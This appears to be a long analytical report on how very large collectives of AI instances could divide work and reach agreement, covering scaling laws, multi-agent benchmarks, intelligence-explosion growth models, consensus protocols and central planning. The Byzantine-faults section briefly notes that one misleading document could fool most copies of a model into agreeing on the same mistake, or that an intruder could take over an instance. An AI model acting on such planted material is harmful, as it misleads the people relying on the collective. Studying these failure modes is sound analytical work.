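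Some coordination costs only increase the number of instances a collective needs. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds an efficiency factor *E* to Amdahl's law, so that *N* agents count as *NE*. If *E* is one half, a team needs twice as many agents to reach a given speed, but its top speed stays the same. The paper argues that dividing the task better usually helps more than adding agents. In the example of the 100-hour job, cutting the design phase to half an hour would double the top speed, while doubling a workforce of a million would barely increase the job's speed.

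### Modules and the links between them

Few large tasks split into completely separate parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the elements within each part interact strongly but the parts affect one another only weakly. His example was a building with solid walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature a few minutes ahead can ignore the other rooms, and to predict it several hours ahead needs only their average temperatures.

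In the same way, a team of instances could work alone for a while and then read a summary of what other teams had done. The weaker the links between teams, the better this works. If a million instances are split into teams of ten, with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = one millionth inside each team, Gunther's formula gives each team the output of 9.17 separate workers. Applying the formula again, with each team counted as one worker and *b* = 0 between teams, gives the following totals.

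| *a* between teams | Output, in separate workers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 917,000 |
| One millionth | 834,000 |
| One ten-thousandth | 83,000 |
| One hundredth | 916 |

If they were not divided into teams, these million instances would together produce only as much as one. Dividing them can make the collective enormously productive, but only if the links between teams are very weak. If *a* between teams is one ten-thousandth, the delay is negligible for two teams, but among 100,000 teams it wastes more than nine tenths of the possible output.

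David Parnas showed in 1972 that the way a designer divides a program affects how much its parts depend on one another. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compares two designs for a small program that makes an alphabetical index. The first has a module for each step, such as reading the lines, sorting them and printing the result, all of which rely on the way the program stores its lines. In the second, each module contains one design decision that is likely to change and hides it from the other modules. Changing how the lines are stored means revising every module in the first design but only one in the second.

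A good interface lowers *b* because an instance has to check its work only against the interface, not against the work of most other instances. It can also lower *a* by replacing one queue with many. Suppose each instance takes 1,000 seconds to write a change to a program, and a shared system takes one second to test and merge it. The system can keep only about 1,000 instances busy. If the designers split the program into 1,000 modules, each with its own queue, a million instances can work at once, provided few changes affect more than one module.

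Someone has to design the interfaces, and this job is hard to divide because the designer needs to understand how the whole system will behave. Brooks thought that a system's design should come from one mind, or from very few minds that agree. In Carlini's compiler project, a person found the division that let 16 agents work on compiling the Linux kernel at once. AI instances could do this too, and several could draft rival designs, but the collective has to choose one before building starts. If the design takes ten hours in a project of 100,000 instance-hours, the collective can finish at most 10,000 times as fast as one instance. A mistake in the design would slow the project more, since the builders on both sides of a faulty interface may have to start again.

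The sociologist James Thompson explained in *Organizations in Action* (1967) why some links take more effort to coordinate than others. Branches of a bank have pooled interdependence. They share a budget and a reputation but do not use one another's output, so common rules are usually enough to coordinate them. A parts factory and an assembly plant have sequential interdependence and need a schedule. An airline's flight crews and maintenance staff have reciprocal interdependence. They keep handing aircraft back and forth, so they have to adjust to each other as they work. Thompson expected organizations to put reciprocal tasks into the same small unit wherever possible, because these take the most effort to coordinate.

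Sequential work can still keep many workers busy at once. On an assembly line, each car passes through the stations in order, while the other stations work on other cars. A collective could run thousands of similar projects this way and finish many each day, but an urgent project would still have to go through every stage.

### Tests on teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of divisible and sequential tasks. An expanded version from 2026 covers 260 combinations of model, task and form of organization. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In one kind of team the agents worked separately, and in the others they had a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so each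 member had less for its own reasoning.

| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 57 to 81% better |
| Web research | 32% | 35% worse to 9% better |
| Office tasks | 63% | 11% worse to 6% better |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 19% worse to 2% better |
| Software repairs | 52% | 2 to 15% worse |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 39 to 70% worse |

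The financial questions divided naturally. One agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. The planning tasks involved crafting objects in the game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. Teams split this work, with one agent looking up the recipe and another checking which materials were available, although any agent could have seen both at once. The agents used much of their budget on messages. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

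Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. If a single agent's success rate was above about 45 per cent, adding agents usually made results worse. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter statistical methods, and this finding held up best.

These results are weak evidence about very large collectives. Most of the teams had three or four members, and even the exploratory tests stopped at nine. The best models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all more than a year old. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each agent in a team had few tokens for reasoning. Developers normally add compute when they add instances, so the loss per agent might be smaller than in these tests.

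Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and measures of coordination. It explains about 37 per cent of the variation in data not used to fit it. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), which summarizes an earlier version with four benchmarks, reports 51 per cent. The fit became worse when the researchers added new kinds of task. A simpler formula, using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36 per cent, so the coordination measures added very little. But the full formula correctly predicted the best form of organization in 87 per cent of the cases not used to fit it, so it seems more useful for choosing between teams than for predicting how well they will do.

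Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, and they treat this as the most efficient size. But the total number of tokens for each application rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest. They did not measure quality or speed, so their results cannot show whether the larger teams were worth the extra tokens.

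### Duplicated research

Dividing research is harder because nobody knows in advance which lines of work will succeed, and several researchers may pursue the same one. Economists include this problem in a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the rate of progress is

*δL*^λ *A*^(1 − β).

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is the productivity of each and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) defines λ as the returns to research effort at a given moment, which separates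 the inefficiency of working in parallel from the effect of easy ideas running out over time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75, which means that 100 times the effort makes research about 30 times as fast. The essay takes this value from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues and calls it conservative. It also cites evidence from Jones and John Williams that λ is above 0.5. A million times the effort would make research 1,000 times as fast if λ were 0.5, about 32,000 times as fast at 0.75, and about 250,000 times as fast at 0.9.

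The penalty may be smaller for AI copies than for people. The same essay cites research by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication in human research to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, because the most talented people join first. Copies of one model are equally able, which suggests a λ closer to 1.

Identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same idea at the same time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four coding agents that were rewriting a program in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor follows. They shared their notes and a log of every attempt. After one agent improved the best version, it and a second agent both started from that version and chose the same next feature. They submitted it two minutes apart and got identical scores. The second agent had read the log only at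 the start of its session. The paper concludes that shared records alone do not coordinate what agents try next, and proposes an adviser that gives them different assignments.

A more serious uncertainty is whether λ stays constant as effort grows. In a note, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Phil Trammell with the point that researchers may first share out the work that divides most easily, leaving later recruits with less and less to do except wait for experiments. Progress could then grow with the logarithm of effort. If the logarithmic formula is set to match a λ of 0.75 at today's level of effort, it gives nearly the same result as Jones's formula for a slight increase. But with a million times the effort, research becomes only about 11 times as fast under the logarithmic formula, compared with 32,000 times under Jones's.

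Recent models of automated AI research mostly keep λ constant. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to a combination of researchers and experimental compute. If the two are poor substitutes, adding AI researchers without more compute achieves little, even when they don't duplicate one another's work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. This requires AI to become efficient, and to take over new research tasks, fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. A lower λ makes both conditions harder to meet. Tadepalli estimates λ together with the model's other parameters from past growth, because the available data are insufficient to separate them. AI efficiency has grown about 1.07 times as fast, in logarithmic terms, as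 the number of researchers at leading laboratories, and acceleration requires a ratio above 1. After allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, Tadepalli found that progress accelerated in 49 per cent of simulations, but warns that this figure is not a probability.

That ratio already includes any duplication that occurred as the laboratories hired more people. If a million copies duplicated one another's work even slightly more than people did, the true ratio could fall below 1.

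Ord adds a limit that does not depend on λ. Each round of improvement takes time, for example to train the next model. If that time has a minimum, the number of rounds per year is limited. A larger collective might make each round more productive, but it could not shorten a round below the minimum.

### Campaigns and negotiations

Strategic work, such as planning a campaign or conducting a negotiation, combines tasks that divide easily with others that barely divide. Thousands of instances can each analyse a different part of the record, simulate a different response by the other side, or draft a different section of an agreement from a common outline. Most of this is pooled work in Thompson's sense. Putting the sections together is reciprocal work, because a definition in one may change the meaning of a promise in another.

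Time spent waiting for an opponent to respond can't be divided among instances. If one instance needs 10,000 hours to prepare for a negotiation with 20 rounds, and the other side takes a day to answer each offer, the whole process takes 10,480 hours. By splitting the preparation, a thousand instances could finish in 490 hours and a million in just over 480, so no collective could be more than about 22 times as fast as one instance. Experiments that build on one another's results cause the same kind of delay.

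Spare instances could use these delays to prepare replies. If the other side has ten plausible answers to each offer, and the collective plans one reply to each answer, a million instances could prepare for every sequence of answers six rounds ahead, with each instance taking one sequence. Each further round requires ten times as many instances, so ten million would reach only seven rounds.

The instances could also produce many rival plans and choose the best. Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve and each plan is independent of the others. The table shows how many standard deviations better than a typical plan the chosen one would be, on average. The last column assumes that the collective's scores for its plans have a correlation of only 0.3 with their true quality.

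| Plans | Perfect judgement | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The first few plans bring most of the gain. A collective that judges plans badly gains no more from a million plans than one that judges them well gains from ten. Copies of one model may also produce plans with the same strengths and weaknesses. If the qualities of any two plans had a correlation of 0.75, every gain in the table would be half as large.

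Parallel attempts are far more valuable when an outside test can identify a success. If each attempt to find a flaw in a program has a one-in-10,000 chance of working, 100,000 independent attempts are almost certain to find one, and running the program will confirm it. A campaign against an intelligent opponent has no such test, because the collective can usually carry out only one plan, and its simulations are only as accurate as its understanding of the opponent.

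Numbers are also a poor substitute for ability in some kinds of strategy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. This was a single game, and voters of mixed ability differ from copies of a strong model, but the crowd's problem was general. The crowd could examine far more moves than Kasparov, but had to settle on one each turn and follow it with others that fitted the same plan.

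In a negotiation, a promise or a threat has force because the other side believes it binds the whole organization, so a thousand instances cannot each make their own. They can negotiate separately with a thousand customers if each instance has a fixed amount to offer. But if the contracts guarantee every customer the lowest price given to anyone, a discount for one customer changes what the collective owes all the others. Every instance then has to learn of the discount before it makes its next offer, and has to know whether another instance is about to grant a bigger one.

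## How fast can a worldwide collective agree?

If those negotiating instances run in data centres on several continents, news of a discount takes time to reach them all. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 km away, so a message takes at least 100 milliseconds and a reply takes at least 100 more. Real cables follow longer routes, and the equipment along them adds delay. This delay, called latency, hardly matters to people, because someone talking at 150 words a minute says only half a word in 200 milliseconds.

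### Distance measured in tokens

A message takes about 200 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to the far side of the Earth and back. In that time, an instance that writes 100 tokens a second, a fairly typical speed for a large model, produces 20 tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second it would produce 2,000, or about 1,500 words. If an instance has to stop after every 500 tokens to consult a colleague on the far side of the Earth, and the colleague always answers at once, it spends about 4% of its time waiting at the slower speed and 80% at the faster one.

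| Writing speed (tokens a second) | Time to write 500 tokens | Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds | 4% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 seconds | 29% | 714 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 seconds | 80% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 seconds | 98% | 2,439 |

Writing 1,000 times as fast gets the work done only about 25 times as fast, and no writing speed could push the overall speed above 2,500. The delay limits the overall speed in the same way that the serial share of a job does in Amdahl's law.

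A collective can avoid most of this delay by putting instances that often consult one another in the same building, where messages take microseconds. But a very large collective may need more electricity than one site can supply, and a single site is vulnerable to fires and floods. An instance can also keep working while it waits for an answer, although it may have to discard that work if the answer differs from what it assumed.

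### Agreement by majority

Fast messages don't prevent every conflict. If instances in New York and Singapore offer the last available discount to two customers at the same moment, each will learn of the other's offer too late. To prevent this, the collective needs consensus, meaning that separate machines agree on one decision and all act on it. The best-known procedure for this is Paxos. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, an equally efficient procedure designed to be easier to understand.

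Suppose three computers, in New York, London and Singapore, each keep a numbered list of the collective's decisions. Raft works like this:

1. The computers elect a leader. A candidate starts a new term and asks the others for their votes. Each computer has one vote per term and a candidate needs two, including its own, so no term can have two leaders.
2. An instance sends a proposal to the leader, in this case New York, which adds it to its list and forwards it to London and Singapore.
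3. London and Singapore add the proposal to their own lists and reply.
4. As soon as New York has one reply, two of the three computers hold the proposal and the decision is final. New York informs everyone else.
5. If the leader goes silent, another computer stands for election. The computers refuse to vote for a candidate whose list is less up to date than their own.

Any two majorities share at least one member, so at least one voter in every later election has a record of the decision and will not vote for a candidate that lacks one.

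London is about 5,600 km from New York, so a decision takes at least 56 milliseconds. New York does not have to wait for a reply from Singapore, which is 15,300 km away. An instance in Singapore that makes a proposal waits at least 209 milliseconds for the result, because its exchange with New York adds 153 milliseconds to the 56. If the London computer fails, New York has to wait for Singapore's reply, and every decision takes at least 153 milliseconds.

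These times do not depend on the size of the collective, because a million instances can read the list without voting on it. A voting group of three computers can keep working if one fails, and a group of five can keep working if two fail. The leader could become a bottleneck if it had to handle every proposal, but the collective can set up separate groups for unrelated decisions. Separate groups cannot speed up a chain of decisions in which each depends on the one before, so a chain of 1,000 takes at least 56 seconds.

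### Google's Spanner

Google built the Spanner database to keep data consistent across the world. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes a design meant for millions of machines in hundreds of data centres. The database divides its data among many groups of computers. Each group keeps copies of its share in several places and uses the Paxos protocol to agree on changes.

The groups must also put changes in the order they happened, even if the changes were made on different continents and no message passed between them. Ordinary clocks differ too much for this. Spanner checks its clocks against GPS receivers and atomic clocks, and each machine tracks how far off its clock might be, usually about 4 milliseconds either way. Spanner gives each change a timestamp and waits until that time has certainly passed everywhere before showing the result. Any change that starts afterwards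 gets a later timestamp.

Corbett and colleagues measured the following average delays. At 1,000 tokens a second, each millisecond costs an instance one token.

| Operation | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waiting out the clock error | 5 |
| Paxos, with data centres less than 1 millisecond apart | 9 |
| Change involving 50 groups | 43 |
| Change involving 200 groups | 151 |
| Google's advertising system: reading data | 9 |
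| Google's advertising system: change at one site | 72 |
| Google's advertising system: change at several sites | 103 |

The advertising system kept two copies of its data on the west coast of the United States and three on the east coast. In one day it read data about 340 times as often as it changed it, so most operations were fast. A collective whose instances mostly look up existing decisions and seldom make new ones would benefit in the same way.

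Failures caused much longer delays. In one test, Corbett and colleagues shut down the data centre that held all the leaders. With advance warning, the leaders handed over to other sites and the system slowed by only 3 to 4 per cent. Without warning, reading almost stopped, and full recovery took about ten seconds. Each leader had a lease, a guarantee that no other computer would replace it for ten seconds, and the other computers had to wait for the leases to expire before electing new leaders. An instance writing 10,000 tokens a second could produce 100,000 tokens in that time. Shorter leases would speed up recovery but require more messages to renew them.

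Newer equipment could probably improve many of these figures, though no equipment can shorten the time light takes to cross the United States in fibre. Corbett and colleagues saw no insurmountable obstacle to reducing the clock error below one millisecond.

### What two theorems rule out

A computer that gets no reply can't tell whether the other machine has crashed or is only slow. Because of this, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985, if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one member may crash, no procedure without randomness can guarantee that the others will agree. Researchers already knew how to reach agreement when delays have a known limit. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the proof settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

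The proof shows that an unlucky order of events can keep a group undecided forever. Whenever one message is about to settle the decision, delaying that message long enough can leave both outcomes possible. The proof does not show that such bad luck is likely, or that agreement is slow in practice. In Raft, for example, two candidates could keep splitting the vote, so each computer waits a random time before standing for election, and one usually stands before the others. Raft never finalizes two conflicting decisions, however long messages take, but it cannot guarantee a decision by a fixed deadline.

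Under the CAP theorem, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability when the network may lose messages between two parts of it. Eric Brewer proposed the theorem in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They call a system consistent if it behaves as though only one copy of the data existed, and available if every working computer answers every request it receives.

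Suppose a cable fault isolates Singapore, and an instance there asks whether the last discount is still available. If the Singapore computer answers from its own list, it may be wrong, because the computer in New York may have just given the discount away. If it waits, the instance has no answer until the cable works again.

The theorem forces a choice between consistency and availability only while links are down. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, people usually misread it as an instruction to pick two of three properties, and then give up consistency to keep their system available. Even while links are down, most users may notice nothing, because New York and London still form a majority and can keep making decisions for every instance that can reach them. A collective can also choose differently for different kinds of work. The Singapore instances might keep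 answering customers' questions during the fault but stop signing contracts.

### Members that send wrong messages

Raft assumes that a faulty computer stops responding. A faulty computer might instead send wrong messages, or send conflicting messages to different computers, which is called a Byzantine fault. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classic result that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement despite *f* Byzantine faults. The group therefore needs four members to tolerate one fault and 31 to tolerate ten, compared with three and 21 if faulty members only stop responding.

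When delays have no limit, a group of *n* members must be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f*, because *f* may never reply. Any two sets of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members, and these shared members prevent the two sets from making conflicting decisions. But *f* of them may be faulty and tell each set something different. At least one shared member must be sound, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, which means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. If delays do have a limit, digital signatures can reduce the number of members needed.

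Tolerating such faults can also take more time. In the worst case, exact agreement with *f* faulty members requires at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages. With ten faulty members and a message time of 100 milliseconds, this takes at least 1.1 seconds.

A shared goal does not prevent these faults, because a member can send wrong messages without intending harm. Spanner's machines compare several time sources and run a procedure to "detect and reject liars", meaning bad clocks. Corbett and colleagues found that bad processors were six times as common as bad clocks. An instance could also misread a file, or an intruder could take control of it.

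The formula assumes that no more than *f* members fail, and copies of one model may be especially likely to violate that assumption. A misleading document that fools one copy may fool most of the others, and they would then quickly agree on the same mistake, because consensus guarantees only that the members make the same decision.

### Working without agreement

A collective can save a good deal of time by arranging its work so that few decisions need agreement. One way is to give each region authority over part of a shared resource. If the collective has 1,000 discounts to offer, it can give 300 to each of three regions and hold 100 in reserve. Each region can then grant discounts immediately and consult the others only when it runs out. This causes some waste, because one region may turn a customer away while another has discounts to spare. Arrow's managers lost money in the same way when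 neither knew how many parts the other had.

Some work needs no agreement because the order in which results arrive makes no difference. *Keeping CALM* (2019) explains the CALM theorem, which identifies such work. A program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them.

For example, thousands of instances searching software for flaws can send their findings to one another in any order and still end up with the same list, because a new report never removes an earlier flaw. But before an instance can conclude that a program has no flaws, it has to know that all the others have finished, since a single late report could overturn that conclusion. Price guarantees involve both kinds of work. Instances can track the lowest price they have heard of without any agreement, but a promise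 that no customer has paid less depends on what everyone else has done. The theorem doesn't provide a method for turning one kind of program into the other, so someone still has to find a way to divide the work.

Instances can also act together by applying the same rule to the same data. If instances in every region follow a rule to stop offering discounts once the published sales total reaches a million, nobody has to send an order. This requires every region to have the same total and the rule to give the same answer everywhere. An ordinary program usually gives the same answer for the same input, but a language model may not, even with identical weights and prompts.

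Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which one model was asked 1,000 times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model always had to choose the most probable next token, so its answers should have been identical, but it gave 80 different ones. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

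This small difference matters in a large group. If each copy independently has a 99.2 per cent chance of making the usual choice, all ten copies in a group will make it 92 per cent of the time, all 100 copies 45 per cent of the time, and all 1,000 copies almost never. Thinking Machines solved the problem with software that always adds in the same order, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

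### Can copies predict one another?

An instance could in principle avoid sending a message by predicting what another copy will do. With identical weights, identical text and the software that Thinking Machines used, it could predict this exactly by running the same calculation. But this takes as much compute as the copy's own reasoning, so predicting a thousand copies would take a thousand times as much. It also requires the copy's full context, which an instance on another continent usually doesn't have. Without it, the instance can only predict what the copy would do given the information they share.

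Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour from a description. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but they did about as well, at 0.28, when asked about AI agents in general. The average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better, at 0.53. A copy may do better if it works through the actual decision instead of describing its own habits.

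Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, using games in which instances could not communicate but knew they were playing copies of themselves. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, an outcome no player can improve on by changing only their own choice. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always beat that equilibrium, and Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of seven kinds of game.

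Eleven smaller models were better at making matching choices than different ones. When two copies had to choose different actions, several of these models came close to the worst possible result because both copies reasoned to the same action. They also did much worse in games with four to six players, especially when each player had three actions instead of two. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test Gemini or GPT in the larger games, so those stronger models might have done better. A collective can often avoid duplicate choices by numbering its instances and having each take the task with its own number. Numbering would also have helped the agents in Anthropic's project, where 18 chose the same branch name.

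Knowing that a partner is a copy can even make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can remove a wall hiding the animal from the other player, for a 5-point penalty, or signal with a light, for no penalty. Removing the wall is the safe choice because the players have never agreed what the light means.

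GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time when it knew nothing about its partner, but only about 5 per cent of the time when the prompt described the partner as an identical instance. It usually turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog, so the signal was useless. Gemini 3 Pro did better with its own copies because it consistently used the light to mean a cat. Newer models were not always more careful. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

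Small differences in context affected the choices too. Hayler and colleagues replaced the on/off light used as a signal with a red or blue light, and translated the game into German. The payoffs stayed the same, but several models changed how often they removed the wall. Two copies that receive the same problem in different words may therefore choose differently. Written principles for coordination helped more than prediction did. With them, the models consistently took the safe choice and earned 5 points, even when paired with a different model. A collective could write such rules once and include them in every instance's brief.

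### Tests of agreement among agents

Agents often fail to agree even when they can talk to each other. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. The agents had 50 rounds to exchange proposals, and the game ended early if two thirds voted to stop. Of the 600 runs without hostile agents, only 41.6 per cent ended in valid agreement, and most of the rest ran out of time. The rate of agreement fell from 46.6 per cent for groups of four to 33.3 per cent for groups of 16.

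The agents ran on small models, and their success depended heavily on the model's ability. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. None of the agents in these runs were hostile, but Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent when the instructions warned that some might be.

Tests with more agents also found that agreement gets harder as groups grow. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash could exchange messages only with their neighbours in a network. Their success at tasks such as reaching consensus and electing a leader fell steadily as groups grew from 20 agents, and was close to zero at 100. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of two to 100 agents and found that the models it used largely failed to coordinate in groups of 50 or more. However, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo and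 Castellano, 2024) found that the largest group able to agree grows exponentially with a model's language ability. For the best models of the time, that group was already larger than a typical informal human group.

None of these tests involved thousands of agents, and a collective would not have to reach agreement by conversation. Anand and Pappas showed how much ordinary software can help. They asked 15 honest agents, running a very small model, to agree on a number while hostile agents tried to prevent agreement. The honest agents often failed, even when hostile agents made up less than a third of the group. When a filter removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the honest agents agreed almost every time. In a smaller test with no hostile agents, the filter raised the success rate from 60 to 100 per cent.

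Software can record which plan the collective has chosen, but the instances still have to work out whether the plan is good and what it means for their own tasks. At present speeds, this takes much longer than sending messages. If a discussion has ten rounds and the instances each write 500 tokens per round at 100 tokens a second, the writing takes 50 seconds, while sending the messages takes one second, even between opposite sides of the Earth. At 10,000 tokens a second, the writing would take half a second, less time than sending the messages.

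## Should a central plan or an internal market assign the work?

Before a collective of a million instances can agree on a plan, somebody has to work out which tasks are worth doing, how much compute each deserves and which instance should do it. A central planner could collect the facts and issue assignments, or the collective could run an internal market in which instances bid for work and pay for compute out of budgets. Economists debated the same choice for whole countries for decades, and much of their reasoning does not depend on the workers being human.

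### The calculation debate

Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not use its resources efficiently because, without private ownership of factories and machines, there would be no real market prices for them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe the debate that followed. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. In Lange's version, the board would raise the price of anything in short supply and cut the price of anything in surplus until supply matched demand.

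Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could give a planning board the facts it needed. Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which ship is half empty, which machine is idle or where there is surplus stock. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, keeps changing and gets lost in statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location and quality. The board would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

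That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices could condense that information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and people who use tin economize on it without needing to know why. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes too. Hayek compared producers to engineers who watch a few dials.

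Hayek added that even a single mind with all the facts would not rework its whole plan after every small change. It would give each resource a number for the value of one more unit, and use those numbers to adjust its plan. Prices might therefore be useful even in a collective that has one goal and whose members own nothing.

A planner has to collect the facts, compute a plan from them and get truthful reports. Soviet managers often misled planners about what their factories could produce, but instances that share a goal have no reason to do this. Collecting the facts and computing the plan would still be problems. Honest reports can be incomplete or use inconsistent categories. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) mentions a researcher on Soviet planning who complained of spending 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent modelling.

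### Can the centre know enough?

Firms already send some of the local knowledge Hayek described to headquarters. In the 1980s, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 it was using a computer system to write each shop's restocking orders. AI can also study recordings and transcripts of experts at work to learn skills that people find hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect AI to produce larger firms with less local discretion.

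Instances could go further and send the centre complete logs of their work, but the centre would then have to get them read. If a million instances each write 100 tokens a second, together they fill a one-million-token context window every hundredth of a second. Reading all of this might be affordable. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, so having other instances read every log once would add 20 per cent to the cost of writing it. But the readers would face the same limits as any other managers when they combined what they had learned.

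Anthropic observes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it. A person can explain a week-long job in an hour, so asking the boss takes relatively little time. An instance that needs as many tokens to explain its situation as to deal with it should usually deal with it without asking, unless the decision affects many others.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters that can follow only some of its units. There are *N* units, and headquarters can process information from *K* of them. Coordinating a unit with the others multiplies the value of its manager's efforts by *λ*. Without headquarters, the manager's efforts would be worth only a share *α* of what they are worth with it. If all the units are alike, central control is better whenever

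*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose *α* is 0.5 and headquarters can follow 100 of its 1,000 units. Central control is then sure to win only if coordination makes the managers' efforts about 15 times as valuable. If headquarters can follow all 1,000, a gain of about 1.5 times is enough. The formula includes *α* because managers put more effort into assets they own. Instances with a shared goal don't need ownership as an incentive, so *α* could be zero for them. The ratio *N*/*K* would still matter, and a centre that could follow a tenth of its units would need a tenfold gain to be sure of winning.

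Some economists doubt that better machines can answer Hayek's argument against central planning. Acemoglu (2023) calls the hope that AI could run a planned economy an interesting thought experiment but only a superficial critique of Hayek. Lynne Kiesling argues in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* that some knowledge does not exist until someone has to choose. Few people could say in advance what they would pay for a can of sparkling water, but they find out when they see one for $1.49 after walking five miles on a hot day. Kiesling adds that no computer, however fast, gives anyone access to another person's mind.

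The centre of a collective can learn what an instance would choose by copying it with its whole context, giving the copy the choice and seeing what it does. This works better than asking the instance, because models predict their own behaviour badly. The centre cannot copy customers, suppliers or opponents, so it would still have to make them real offers to learn what they would accept. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* raises a related objection, that AI models learn from patterns that markets have produced and so cannot make markets unnecessary.

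### How long does a plan take to compute?

Shortly before his death in 1965, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that planning would take far longer. He considered linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable set of outputs that the available resources allow. For a plan with *n* quantities to choose and about as many constraints, the best methods he knew of took roughly *n*^3.5 steps, up to a constant factor. A plan 1,000 times as large therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

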